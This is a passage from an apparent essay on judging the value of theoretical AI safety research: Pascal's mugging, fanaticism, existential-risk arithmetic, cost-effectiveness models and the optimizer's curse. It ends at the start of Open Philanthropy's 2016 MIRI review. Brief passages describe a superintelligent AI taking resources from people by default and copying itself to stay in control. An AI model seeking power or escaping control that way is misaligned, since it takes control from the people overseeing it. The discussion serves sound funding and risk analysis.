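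Pascal has a better answer earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming back with 100 livres but a much lower chance of coming back with 20,000. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that it might fall this fast because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of X others, so the chance that any particular person is in that position should shrink as X grows.

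Yudkowsky identified a drawback of this rule in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who follows the rule must still refuse, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome such a low prior probability. The rule requires far less evidence for claims about the real future. Yudkowsky calculates that if the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior probability of being among the humans who determine its fate is about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that, and he thinks ordinary experience can supply them. Hanson's rule therefore protects against the mugger but does not refute Bostrom's calculation about existential risk.

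A Pascal's mugging doesn't have to involve magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it. A research proposal usually has better evidence behind it than the stranger does. But if its author answers every doubt about the chance of success by pointing to the size of the future, they are using an argument the stranger could also use.

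### Yudkowsky's denial

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematical theory of safe AI. Critics often accused MIRI of relying on a Pascal's mugging. He rejected the charge in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), writing, "I don't multiply tiny probabilities by huge impacts." He thinks people who stake their lives on odds of 1 in 10,000 will nearly always fail, however large the prize.

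He was more specific in a comment headed *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. A critic had told him that a talk in support of the institute relied on a 1 in 2,000 chance. Before watching the recording, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk's argument if it gave the research no higher chance than that of saving the world. He found this calculation instead:

| Factor in the talk | Probability |
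|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds advanced AI | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason they manage | 30% |
| Product | 7.7% |

Yudkowsky did not endorse all of these numbers, but he said that sane people found internet companies on a 7% chance of a large payoff. The critic objected to the 30%. For a donor, it would have to mean a 30% chance that humanity survives if the institute gets funding and dies if it doesn't, and he doubted that any donor could be so confident in their choice. The other three factors multiply to 25.6%, so the total falls below 1 in 2,000 if the factor he disputed is less than 0.2%. Yudkowsky's promise would then have obliged him to disown the argument. So he and the critic disagreed about counterfactual impact, and neither defended betting on a tiny probability.

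Yudkowsky also distinguished between a whole effort's chance of success and what one dollar adds to it. Each extra dollar will always add very little to the chance of success of a large project that either succeeds or fails. He would call funding such a project Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working. He added that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a larger chance of an equally large effect, and even someone who gives small probabilities their full weight should choose that one.

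Probabilities can also be too low. In the 1930s the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Yudkowsky thinks nothing in physics justified such a low figure and suspects Fermi made it up to suit the role of the sceptic. He warns that people can make almost anything seem improbable by listing conditions that must all hold and leaving out the alternative routes. A reviewer would make the same mistake by forgetting that the five-factor product for an impact claim covers only one route.

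### Should tiny probabilities count in full?

If a project really has only a tiny chance of success, a funder has to decide whether to follow expected value anyway. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) begins with a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or on speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is some tiny chance that this donation would make the research succeed and allow infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and it still would if the bednets saved a billion lives.

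Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" to mean the claim that a gamble with any chance of success above zero, however small, is better than any guaranteed benefit if its finite prize is large enough. He thinks people should accept this claim because rejecting it has worse consequences.

One of his arguments, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, starts from the claim that saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again also seems worthwhile if the number of lives rises enough, and so on. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

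In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, no matter how good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. A timid theory sometimes permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must deny transitivity. According to Greaves and MacAskill, Beckstead and Thomas also show that timidity leads to implausibly extreme risk aversion in some cases and makes choices depend on parts of the world they cannot affect.

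Wilkinson develops the last problem using ancient Egypt. Suppose someone refuses a long shot but accepts stochastic dominance, a very weak principle. On this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. The total includes the value of what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody knows exactly. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot becomes the better option by stochastic dominance. So the person has to change their mind because they are uncertain about events that their choice cannot affect. They may even know that if they researched the past thoroughly, they would refuse the long shot again whatever they found.

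The main objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd to let people die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an enormous payoff. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. This is a good reason to distrust people who treat such chances alike, but only weak support for giving full weight to a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

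The philosopher Bradley Monton holds that people should ignore outcomes whose probability is small enough. Wilkinson calls one of Monton's arguments "YOLO" (you only live once). A common defence of maximising expected value is that it gives good results over many repeated choices, but nobody lives long enough for gambles with tiny chances to average out. Wilkinson finds this argument reasonable for choices about one's own life. He finds it less compelling in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and enough fanatical choices will eventually produce a good result.

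Whether Wilkinson's reply works depends on how small the probability is. About 300 independent projects with a 1% chance each would very probably produce at least one success, and a society can afford to fund that many. If each project had a 10⁻²⁰ chance, it would take about 3 × 10²⁰ of them to be as confident of a success. Safety projects are also not independent, since humanity may develop superhuman AI only once. Monton's argument is therefore strong against Bostrom's second calculation but weak against ordinary research with a 1% chance of success.

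Ignoring probabilities below some threshold has its own problems. Wherever the threshold lies, a slight difference in probability across it outweighs any difference in the number of lives, which is the timidity Beckstead and Thomas describe. A group and its members can also reach different conclusions using the same threshold. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and a $10,000 share of it has a 1 in 10 billion chance. With a threshold of one in a billion, the programme would be worth funding, but none of the 100,000 donors who could pay for it would have a reason to give. Voting raises the same problem. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters. In an election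 with more than ten million voters, the chance of deciding the result would give no reason to vote to someone who ignores one in a million chances.

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their case might fail. They still think society can treat its chances of reducing existential risk as ordinary ones, because people already act on small probabilities when they wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to reduce a one in a million risk of death. They are less sure that individual donors can treat their own chances this way.

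In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can sometimes violate formal decision theory without being irrational. If it leads to paradox when values are huge, they can do without it, as humans have for most of their history. A funder who accepts this doesn't have to choose among Beckstead and Thomas's three options, but would still have to decide when the theory stops being useful.

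### Thorstad's objection to the stakes

All of this assumes that the stakes are astronomical, which the philosopher David Thorstad also disputes. Bostrom treats the 10¹⁶ lives that Earth has room for as the expected loss from a catastrophe, but this is the expected number only if humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* begins with this problem of cumulative risk. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need an average risk per century below about two in a million. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving just 100 centuries is about 1 in 5 billion.

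His simple model shows how much this matters. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the risk of extinction in every century be r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries.

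Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only the value of one century, because the same danger returns in the next. The gain is larger if later centuries are better than this one. For example, if each century's value rises steadily (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the gain becomes fv/r, which is five times as much when r is 20%.

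In this model, the AI estimate from Greaves and MacAskill is much lower. Their $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If v is ten billion lives and r is 20%, that is one part in 20,000 of the risk, and it gains 500,000 lives. That is $2,000 per life, twice as good as their figure for bednets, compared with 4,000 times as good in the restricted row of the table. If r were 2%, the same absolute reduction would gain ten times as many lives. Harris, in a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, lists as one of the paper's findings that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

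A project with a substantial effect can still be extremely valuable. If the 20% takeover risk in ARC's example were all of this century's existential risk, reducing it to 19.6% would give f = 2% and a gain of 200 million lives.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which better technology or institutions will keep it safe. If the risk then becomes much lower, surviving this century could lead to a very long future. The table shows the gain for a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards.

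| Length of the dangerous period | Gain, as a multiple of fv |
|---|---|
| This century only | 2,000 |
| 10 centuries | 270 |
| 20 centuries | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1.04 |
| Permanent | 1 |

Thorstad answers that the reply works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is extremely low. He argues that the usual reasons for expecting this, such as growing wisdom or the settlement of space, are not strong enough. Advanced AI is another possible reason. Greaves and MacAskill describe how a superintelligent AI could monitor every aspect of society and copy itself indefinitely, which would let it stay in control for as long as civilisation lasts. A well-behaved AI with that much power might keep later risks very low. A proposal for theoretical safety research that counts on an astronomical future relies on some assumption of this kind and should state it.

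Thorstad's objection is also less secure than it looks in the model. Even a 1% chance that the danger ends this century, leaving a later risk of 0.01%, adds an expected gain of about 20 times fv. If the later risk is one in a billion, the same 1% chance adds about two million times fv. The stakes therefore remain astronomical unless one is almost certain that the danger will not end this way, or gives small chances of vast futures less than their full weight.

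### Two separate disputes

Wilkinson and Monton disagree about whether small probabilities should count in full, while Yudkowsky and his critic disagreed about whether the institute's probability was small in the first place. People often confuse these two questions when they call a proposal a Pascal's mugging, but answering one doesn't settle the other. Someone who agrees with Monton can still fund ARC if its 10% estimate is roughly right, and someone who agrees with Wilkinson can still turn down a proposal because another has a better chance of reducing the same risk.

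The second dispute usually matters more to a funder choosing between theoretical projects, and evidence can help to settle it. Holden Karnofsky's argument for correcting noisy estimates, covered in the next section, is part of that dispute because it concerns how far to believe a stated probability.

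## Numerical models of research value and the errors they carry

Most impact claims for theoretical research consist of a few guesses multiplied together. Some people have tried to improve on this by publishing models whose formulas and inputs readers can check and change. These models stop at different points between research and its benefits. The Center for AI Safety counts years of useful research, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt estimates the return on working on a problem, and the think tank Rethink Priorities goes further and estimates years of life saved. Models that extend further toward the final benefit rely more on inputs that nobody has measured.

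### Quality-adjusted research years

In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year's work, starting now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The subject must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant in a training programme, the Center calculates

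QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

over 60 years, once with the programme and once without it. The difference is the benefit.

In the Center's simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, with a 58-year career, and would have done irrelevant research without the programme. Each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

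Modelling a real programme requires more inputs, and the estimate changes a great deal as the Center adds them. These are its figures for a $50,000 scheme of undergraduate research stipends.

| Inputs included so far | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Costs and number of students | 560 |
| Career prospects | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving the field and time discount | 340 |

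Much of the final drop comes from the time discount. The Center treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, a year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, as AI systems come to resemble the dangerous ones, would value a year of research now at only 0.23 years of that later research, which is lower by a factor of 26.

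The budgets and student numbers are largely based on programmes that had already run. Staff and practitioners supplied most of the other inputs, which the Center calls "first-pass guesses". The Center counts a professor as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. The weight for relevance matters most, and the Center acknowledges that two plausible views of it could change the final impact estimate by three orders of magnitude. For a theoretical project, this weight would have to cover whether a theorem applies to real AI, whether developers adopt it and how much risk it then removes.

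The Center estimates that paying an exceptional scientist $500,000 for one year buys 84 QARYs, because it assumes ten times the average ability and ten times the standard relevance, less a small discount. In its companion model for professionals, a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produces 150 QARYs, because the event is assumed to slightly shift what many attendees later study. The size of that shift is based on practitioners' impressions, not surveys of the attendees. The rankings of student programmes are more stable than the totals, since most of the programmes would produce researchers at about the same time and the discount affects them similarly.

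### Problems of unknown difficulty

QARYs measure effort, and a funder of theory also needs to know how likely the effort is to solve the problem. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem yields completely once people have spent some amount D on it, and not before. If nobody knows D even to the nearest order of magnitude, he suggests treating every order of magnitude between a lower limit x and an upper limit y as equally likely. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

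ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose the limits are $1 million and $1 billion. Each doubling of total spending adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. An extra dollar therefore helps less as the total grows.

The same reasoning reveals a mistake in estimates of one researcher's value. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* objected to dividing the field's 10% chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it, and proposed spreading the gains over doublings of effort instead. With 1,000 researchers, the division gives 0.01 percentage points each. If doubling the field adds one percentage point, the next researcher adds only 1 ÷ (1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.0014 points, which is about a seventh as much.

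Many problems would be solved eventually anyway, so extra money mostly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt derives a simple formula for the benefit of each extra dollar:

value per dollar = (B ÷ R) × p ÷ ln(y/z)

One model estimates the return on each dollar of research as pB ÷ (R ln(y/z)), where B is the annual benefit of a solution, R is current annual spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. In its nuclear fusion example, the benefit is $1,000 billion a year, spending is $5 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success before total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each dollar then returns 200 × 0.5 ÷ 4.6, or about $22. Someone could look up the annual spending, but the other inputs are guesses.

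The logarithm makes the result fairly insensitive to difficulty. If success might take 10,000 times the spending to date instead of 100 times, the return only halves, to $11. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* similarly argues that tractability varies much less between problems than scale or neglect does. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that a single figure for difficulty can still mislead. If y/z is equally likely to be ten or a million, the average of 1/ln(y/z) is 0.25, but the reciprocal of the average logarithm is 0.12.

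The same protection doesn't apply to p, the probability of success. Lowering p from 50% to 0.5% cuts the estimated return a hundredfold, and p could be that low for a theoretical agenda, which may be trying to prove something false. Cotton-Barratt thinks his assumptions usually introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three, but he is discussing problems that people can plausibly solve. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, his overview of the series, lists applications to medical research and neglected diseases, where there is some record of past progress.

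AI safety also has a deadline, which the fusion formula leaves out. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares work for a future in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years ahead. The value of "soon" work relative to "later" work is the product of three ratios:

- how likely the soon scenario is compared with the later one (median guess 0.22)
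- how relevant present work is to each (1.5)
- how much more work the later problem will eventually receive (10)

The product is 3.3, so soon work looks about three times as valuable. But Cotton-Barratt also built a version in which work done now attracts more work in future. It replaces the last two ratios with the amount of past work on each problem (median 3). The product is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so later work looks more valuable.

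Between five and eight researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford guessed each of these inputs. Using the lowest guess for every ratio in the first version gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153.

Cotton-Barratt set out to improve these estimates in a project with a recommended grant of $119,670 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. He planned to use existing forecasts of when AI would arrive, historical evidence of how well people had prepared for distant problems, and more expert judgement. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) reports a one-day workshop, outlines for a research agenda and informal models of the main parameters, but gives no numerical results. By then, Cotton-Barratt had decided that the model also needed to distinguish futures in which one actor with AI gains a decisive advantage.

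The project abstract says that theoretical work is preferable for more distant scenarios and direct safety work for nearer ones. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, which is very far from the guesses of 2015. By the abstract's reasoning, a forecast like his should lower the value of new theory unless AI can also speed up the theorists.

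### The 3% megaproject

Rethink Priorities released its cross-cause model in November 2023. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by how many years of healthy life they add per $1,000. Users give a range for each input instead of a single number. The software draws 150,000 random combinations of these inputs and calculates a result for each.

A separate module for research multiplies the chance of finding a better intervention by the amount of money that would move to it and the improvement in effectiveness, and subtracts what the research money could have done otherwise. It covers only research on global health and animal welfare. Anyone assessing AI safety has to use the module for projects that act on risk directly, where the average effect is

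chance of any effect × (chance it helps × benefit − chance it backfires × harm)

The model converts the change in risk into years of life by simulating how long humanity survives and how far it spreads.

The default settings include an AI safety megaproject that costs at least $8 billion and has a 97.3% chance of making no difference. Any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good and 30% likely to be bad, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The project's expected value is therefore 2.7% × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6% of the value of certain success.

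One reader rounded the 2.7% to 3%, called it the chance of success, and objected that $8 billion should buy more than that. A member of the team replied that money might not solve the problem if it was very hard and would not be needed if it was easy. Even if the difficulty was intermediate, the team member added, getting a solution adopted would be "extremely daunting". The 3% combines guesses about solving the problem, adoption and counterfactual impact, and readers could dispute these more easily if they were given separately.

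The same team member then conceded that so much money would probably "shake things up", so perhaps the chance of an effect should be higher and the chance that the effect is good should be lower. At 10% and 55%, the project becomes 2.5 times as valuable as before if harms are 30% as large as benefits, but slightly less valuable than under the default chances if harms are as large as benefits. The size of the possible harm matters as much as the 3% that the reader disputed.

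Other readers found that a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, and that the megaproject was more likely to fail than a small AI project. The team replied that people should put "very little trust" in the default values. It had hoped to supply expert estimates but could not get agreement on them. One reader warned that many users would adopt the defaults anyway.

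The model's benchmarks for health charities draw on the work of outside charity evaluators such as GiveWell, but its inputs for existential risk have no comparable evidence. When users allow for a long future, 150,000 draws are too few to show whether the average result is positive, and Rethink Priorities needed billions. The model also draws every input independently. If projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread fastest through space, the average could become hugely negative. Rethink Priorities has since started a fund that uses a later cross-cause model, so judgements about such inputs now affect where donors' money goes.

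### Reworking the GovAI estimate

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Nuño Sempere, 2022) follows its comparison of grants with a quick estimate of the value of GovAI, an AI governance research centre then at Oxford. Although GovAI does not study mathematics, the estimate has the same form as an impact claim for a theorem and is short enough to check by hand.

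Sempere gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) before 2030. He gave a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the developer. In that case, he thought GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The reduction in risk is

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

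or 16.2 basis points. Sempere's published figure is 8.1, because he multiplied by the initial 50% as well. That was a mistake, since the rise of five percentage points already takes the starting point into account.

The five points are also the weakest input. Sempere chose five mostly because Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, was now in charge of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from below 0.5 points to above five.

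Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges, such as 1% to 30% for AI before 2030 and 0.1 to 10 points for GovAI's effect, and reported a result of 52 basis points. But the averages of his ranges, about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 points, multiply to 0.052%, or 5.2 basis points. The published result is ten times too high, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. A tenfold mistake is hard to notice in a model this uncertain. Sempere saw that the result was six times his earlier figure, but wrote that a difference of about an order of magnitude was not surprising.

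He used a third figure, 72 basis points, to estimate the result's value in dollars. Linch Zhang, another researcher, had estimated that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each basis point of existential risk removed.

| Version of the estimate | Basis points | Value at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers, as published | 8.1 | $0.8–8 billion |
| Single numbers, multiplied correctly | 16.2 | $1.6–16 billion |
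| Ranges, as published | 52 | $5–52 billion |
| Ranges, recalculated | 5.2 | $0.5–5 billion |
| Figure used for the price | 72 | $7–72 billion |

Sempere concluded that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity if the estimate was right. The corrections don't change this, since even $500 million is more than a thousand times the $430,000 that Open Philanthropy granted for the centre's work in 2018. But they would matter to a funder comparing GovAI with another project, because the highest figure is 14 times the lowest.

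The outcomes behind the recalculated average also vary widely. The median is only about 1.1 basis points, and the middle 90% run from roughly 0.06 to 21 basis points. Most of the average comes from unlikely cases in which several inputs are high together. A funder who wants to maximise expected value should use the average, but its size depends heavily on where Sempere set the upper ends of his ranges.

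### What a basis point costs

Funders can compare projects by dividing each project's cost by the number of basis points of risk it removes. The table includes both the prices people think funders should be willing to pay per basis point and the costs implied by estimates of what spending would achieve.

| Source of the price | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|
| Zhang's estimate of what to pay | $100 million–$1 billion |
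| Median of prices collected by a commenter on the cross-cause model | $460 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI safety spending | $10 billion at most |
| The AI megaproject, using a reader's figure of 0.6% less risk | $130–330 million |
| GovAI's 2018 grant, recalculated | $27,000–83,000 |

The megaproject's price assumes that 0.6% is an absolute reduction in risk. If it means 0.6% of a 20% risk, the price is five times as high. The reader's calculation also omitted the chance that the project would backfire. GovAI looks cheap partly because its price is calculated as if one grant produced everything the centre achieved. Each price per basis point is an estimate, as uncertain as the reduction in risk used to calculate it.

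### Why the best proposal disappoints

Even when reviewers are careful and their errors cancel out on average, a funder who picks the highest-rated proposal should expect to overestimate its value, because a proposal is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the funder should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by that amount.

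The curse grows with noise and with the number of proposals. Suppose the true values of 20 proposals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around zero, the value of an average proposal. Reviewers' estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2, so the estimates themselves have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's estimated value averages 1.87 × 2.24, or about 4.2.

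Most of that apparent value is luck. The best correction is to multiply each estimate by the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

shrinkage factor = 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2

The winner is therefore worth about 0.8 on average. That is more than the average of zero from choosing at random, but less than half the 1.87 the funder would get if it could see the true values and pick the best proposal.

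Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, argued for this kind of correction in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He argued that a funder should start with a prior, which is the value they would expect a project to have before seeing its estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. In the example, the prior is that a proposal is worth zero, give or take 1.

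Shrinkage leaves the order of the estimates unchanged if they are all equally noisy, but it can change the order when some are better supported than others. A modest experimental project with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5 has a shrinkage factor of 0.8, so it is worth 1.6 on average, twice as much as the speculative project with an estimate of 4.2.

Karnofsky also pointed out that a larger claim can deserve less weight. If the likely error is always as large as the estimate, as it might be when a proponent claims bigger stakes without better evidence, an estimate of x shrinks to x ÷ (1 + x²). A claim of 1 then becomes 0.5, a claim of 4 becomes 0.24, and a claim of 10 becomes 0.1. Someone who applied this rule would not give their wallet to Pascal's mugger. He also worried that funders who took such estimates literally would reward the projects they knew least about and have no reason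 to investigate them.

### The prior is also a guess

The accuracy of the correction depends on the prior. If the true values of the 20 proposals have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the shrinkage factor rises to 0.5 and an estimate of 4.2 shrinks to 2.1. With a standard deviation of 3, it shrinks to 2.9. A funder can't learn the right standard deviation from the estimates alone, because widely scattered estimates could reflect real differences between the proposals or poor reviewing.

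The shape of the prior matters even more for exceptional projects. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, only about one proposal in a billion is worth more than 6. A funder with this prior has almost ruled out a breakthrough before reading any applications, and will revise an estimate of 10 down to 2.

Now suppose that 1% of proposals are worth 10 and the rest follow the same normal distribution. An estimate of 4.2 still shrinks to about 0.8, since it is much more likely to come from an ordinary project that was overestimated. But an estimate of 10 hardly shrinks, because an ordinary project would almost never receive one. People who believe that a few theoretical results are worth more than all the others combined can reasonably object to Karnofsky's correction on these grounds.

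Published estimates suggest that huge errors are more common than their objection assumes. Sempere's estimate with ranges was wrong by a factor of ten, and Bostrom's printed figure for the value of reducing risk was wrong by a factor of ten billion. If one ordinary proposal in a hundred gets an estimate of around 10 through a blunder, an estimate of 10 is about as likely to come from a blunder as from a breakthrough, and the adjusted estimate is roughly 5. A funder would then gain more from checking the arithmetic than from debating the prior.

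*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016) shows how these choices affect estimates of AI safety's value. It assumes the logarithms of projects' values follow a normal distribution, so shrinkage applies to orders of magnitude. For instance, if true values typically vary by one order of magnitude and estimates err by two, a project that looks 100,000 times better than the median is probably about ten times better. If true values vary by two orders of magnitude instead, it is probably about 300 times better.

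Before shrinkage, the model's estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times its estimate for animal advocacy. After shrinkage, the AI safety estimate was half the animal advocacy estimate, because it was much less certain. AI safety ranked higher again only when the prior's standard deviation rose to three orders of magnitude. A prior with a fatter tail also favours speculative projects.

The model also contained a blunder. In its original version, persuading AI researchers to care about animals came out at least ten times better than anything else tested. A correction in June 2016 reduced the initial estimate by several orders of magnitude, which put the option slightly below AI safety research.

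### Multiplying too many pessimistic steps

Shrinkage guards against inflated estimates, but multiplying many probabilities can also make a project look worse than it is. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) is a well-known example of this method, though it estimates a danger instead of a project's success. Carlsmith split the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. None of the six looks extreme, but adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12%.

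Carlsmith thought he would add perhaps a percentage point or two to his estimate for catastrophes that did not fit his six steps. A commenter replied that this still showed "an awful lot of confidence", because events seemed to be heading for catastrophe unless something surprising happened. They disagreed partly about which outcome to treat as the default. A person who has to justify each step to catastrophe can reach a very different answer than if they had to justify each step to safety.

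Experts also disagree widely about individual steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that one expert may give 15% where another gives 80%. If two experts disagree by that much in the same direction on three steps, the products of their estimates differ by a factor of about 150. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, responds to such uncertainty by giving each step a range, and reaches a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argues that "means are misleading" in these models and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. A funder deciding what a reduction in risk is worth still needs the mean, even if these figures fairly describe the most likely world, because the less likely worlds with high risk contain much of the expected harm.

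In a research proposal, the usual mistake is to treat every failed step as the end of the project. Suppose a plan has six steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying these gives the whole plan a 1.6% chance. If researchers who fail at a step have a 30% chance of finding a way round it, the chance of passing each step rises to 65%, and the plan's chance rises to 7.5%, almost five times higher. A reviewer can also underestimate the plan's chance by forgetting that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded. A team that has solved the first three problems has probably shown that its approach is sound and its members are capable, so its chance of solving the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

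Adding routes to impact can inflate the estimate, since a proponent can always imagine another. Each route needs a stated mechanism and a probability, and routes that depend on the same assumption will tend to fail together. For example, if three independent routes each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%, but if all three require the same unproved conjecture to be true, that chance can't exceed the probability of the conjecture.

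Sempere's GovAI estimate contains this error as well as the ones that inflate it. It counts GovAI's effect only in the 3.2% of futures in which DeepMind builds general AI in Britain before 2030. If GovAI's work improved the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points in the other 96.8%, that would add 9.7 basis points, nearly twice the recalculated estimate.

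## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016 Open Philanthropy evaluated theoretical safety research by asking experts to read papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit Yudkowsky co-founded. This differs from building a numerical model of the research's value, which can be done without reading the papers. The review is the best-documented attempt to judge a speculative programme of safety theory, because Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the reviews, and MIRI published its advance predictions of what reviewers would think.

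From 2013, MIRI focused on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligent AI would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. MIRI thought that designing a safe superintelligent AI would require a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that existing theory had basic gaps.

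One gap is logical uncertainty. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is 7. The definition of pi settles the question, so the traditional theory gives the claim a probability of either 0 or 1, although nobody knows which. A sensible reasoner would give it a probability of about one in ten and make sure the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1. Four of the five results reviewed dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth dealt with reflection, which is how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

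### The review and its findings

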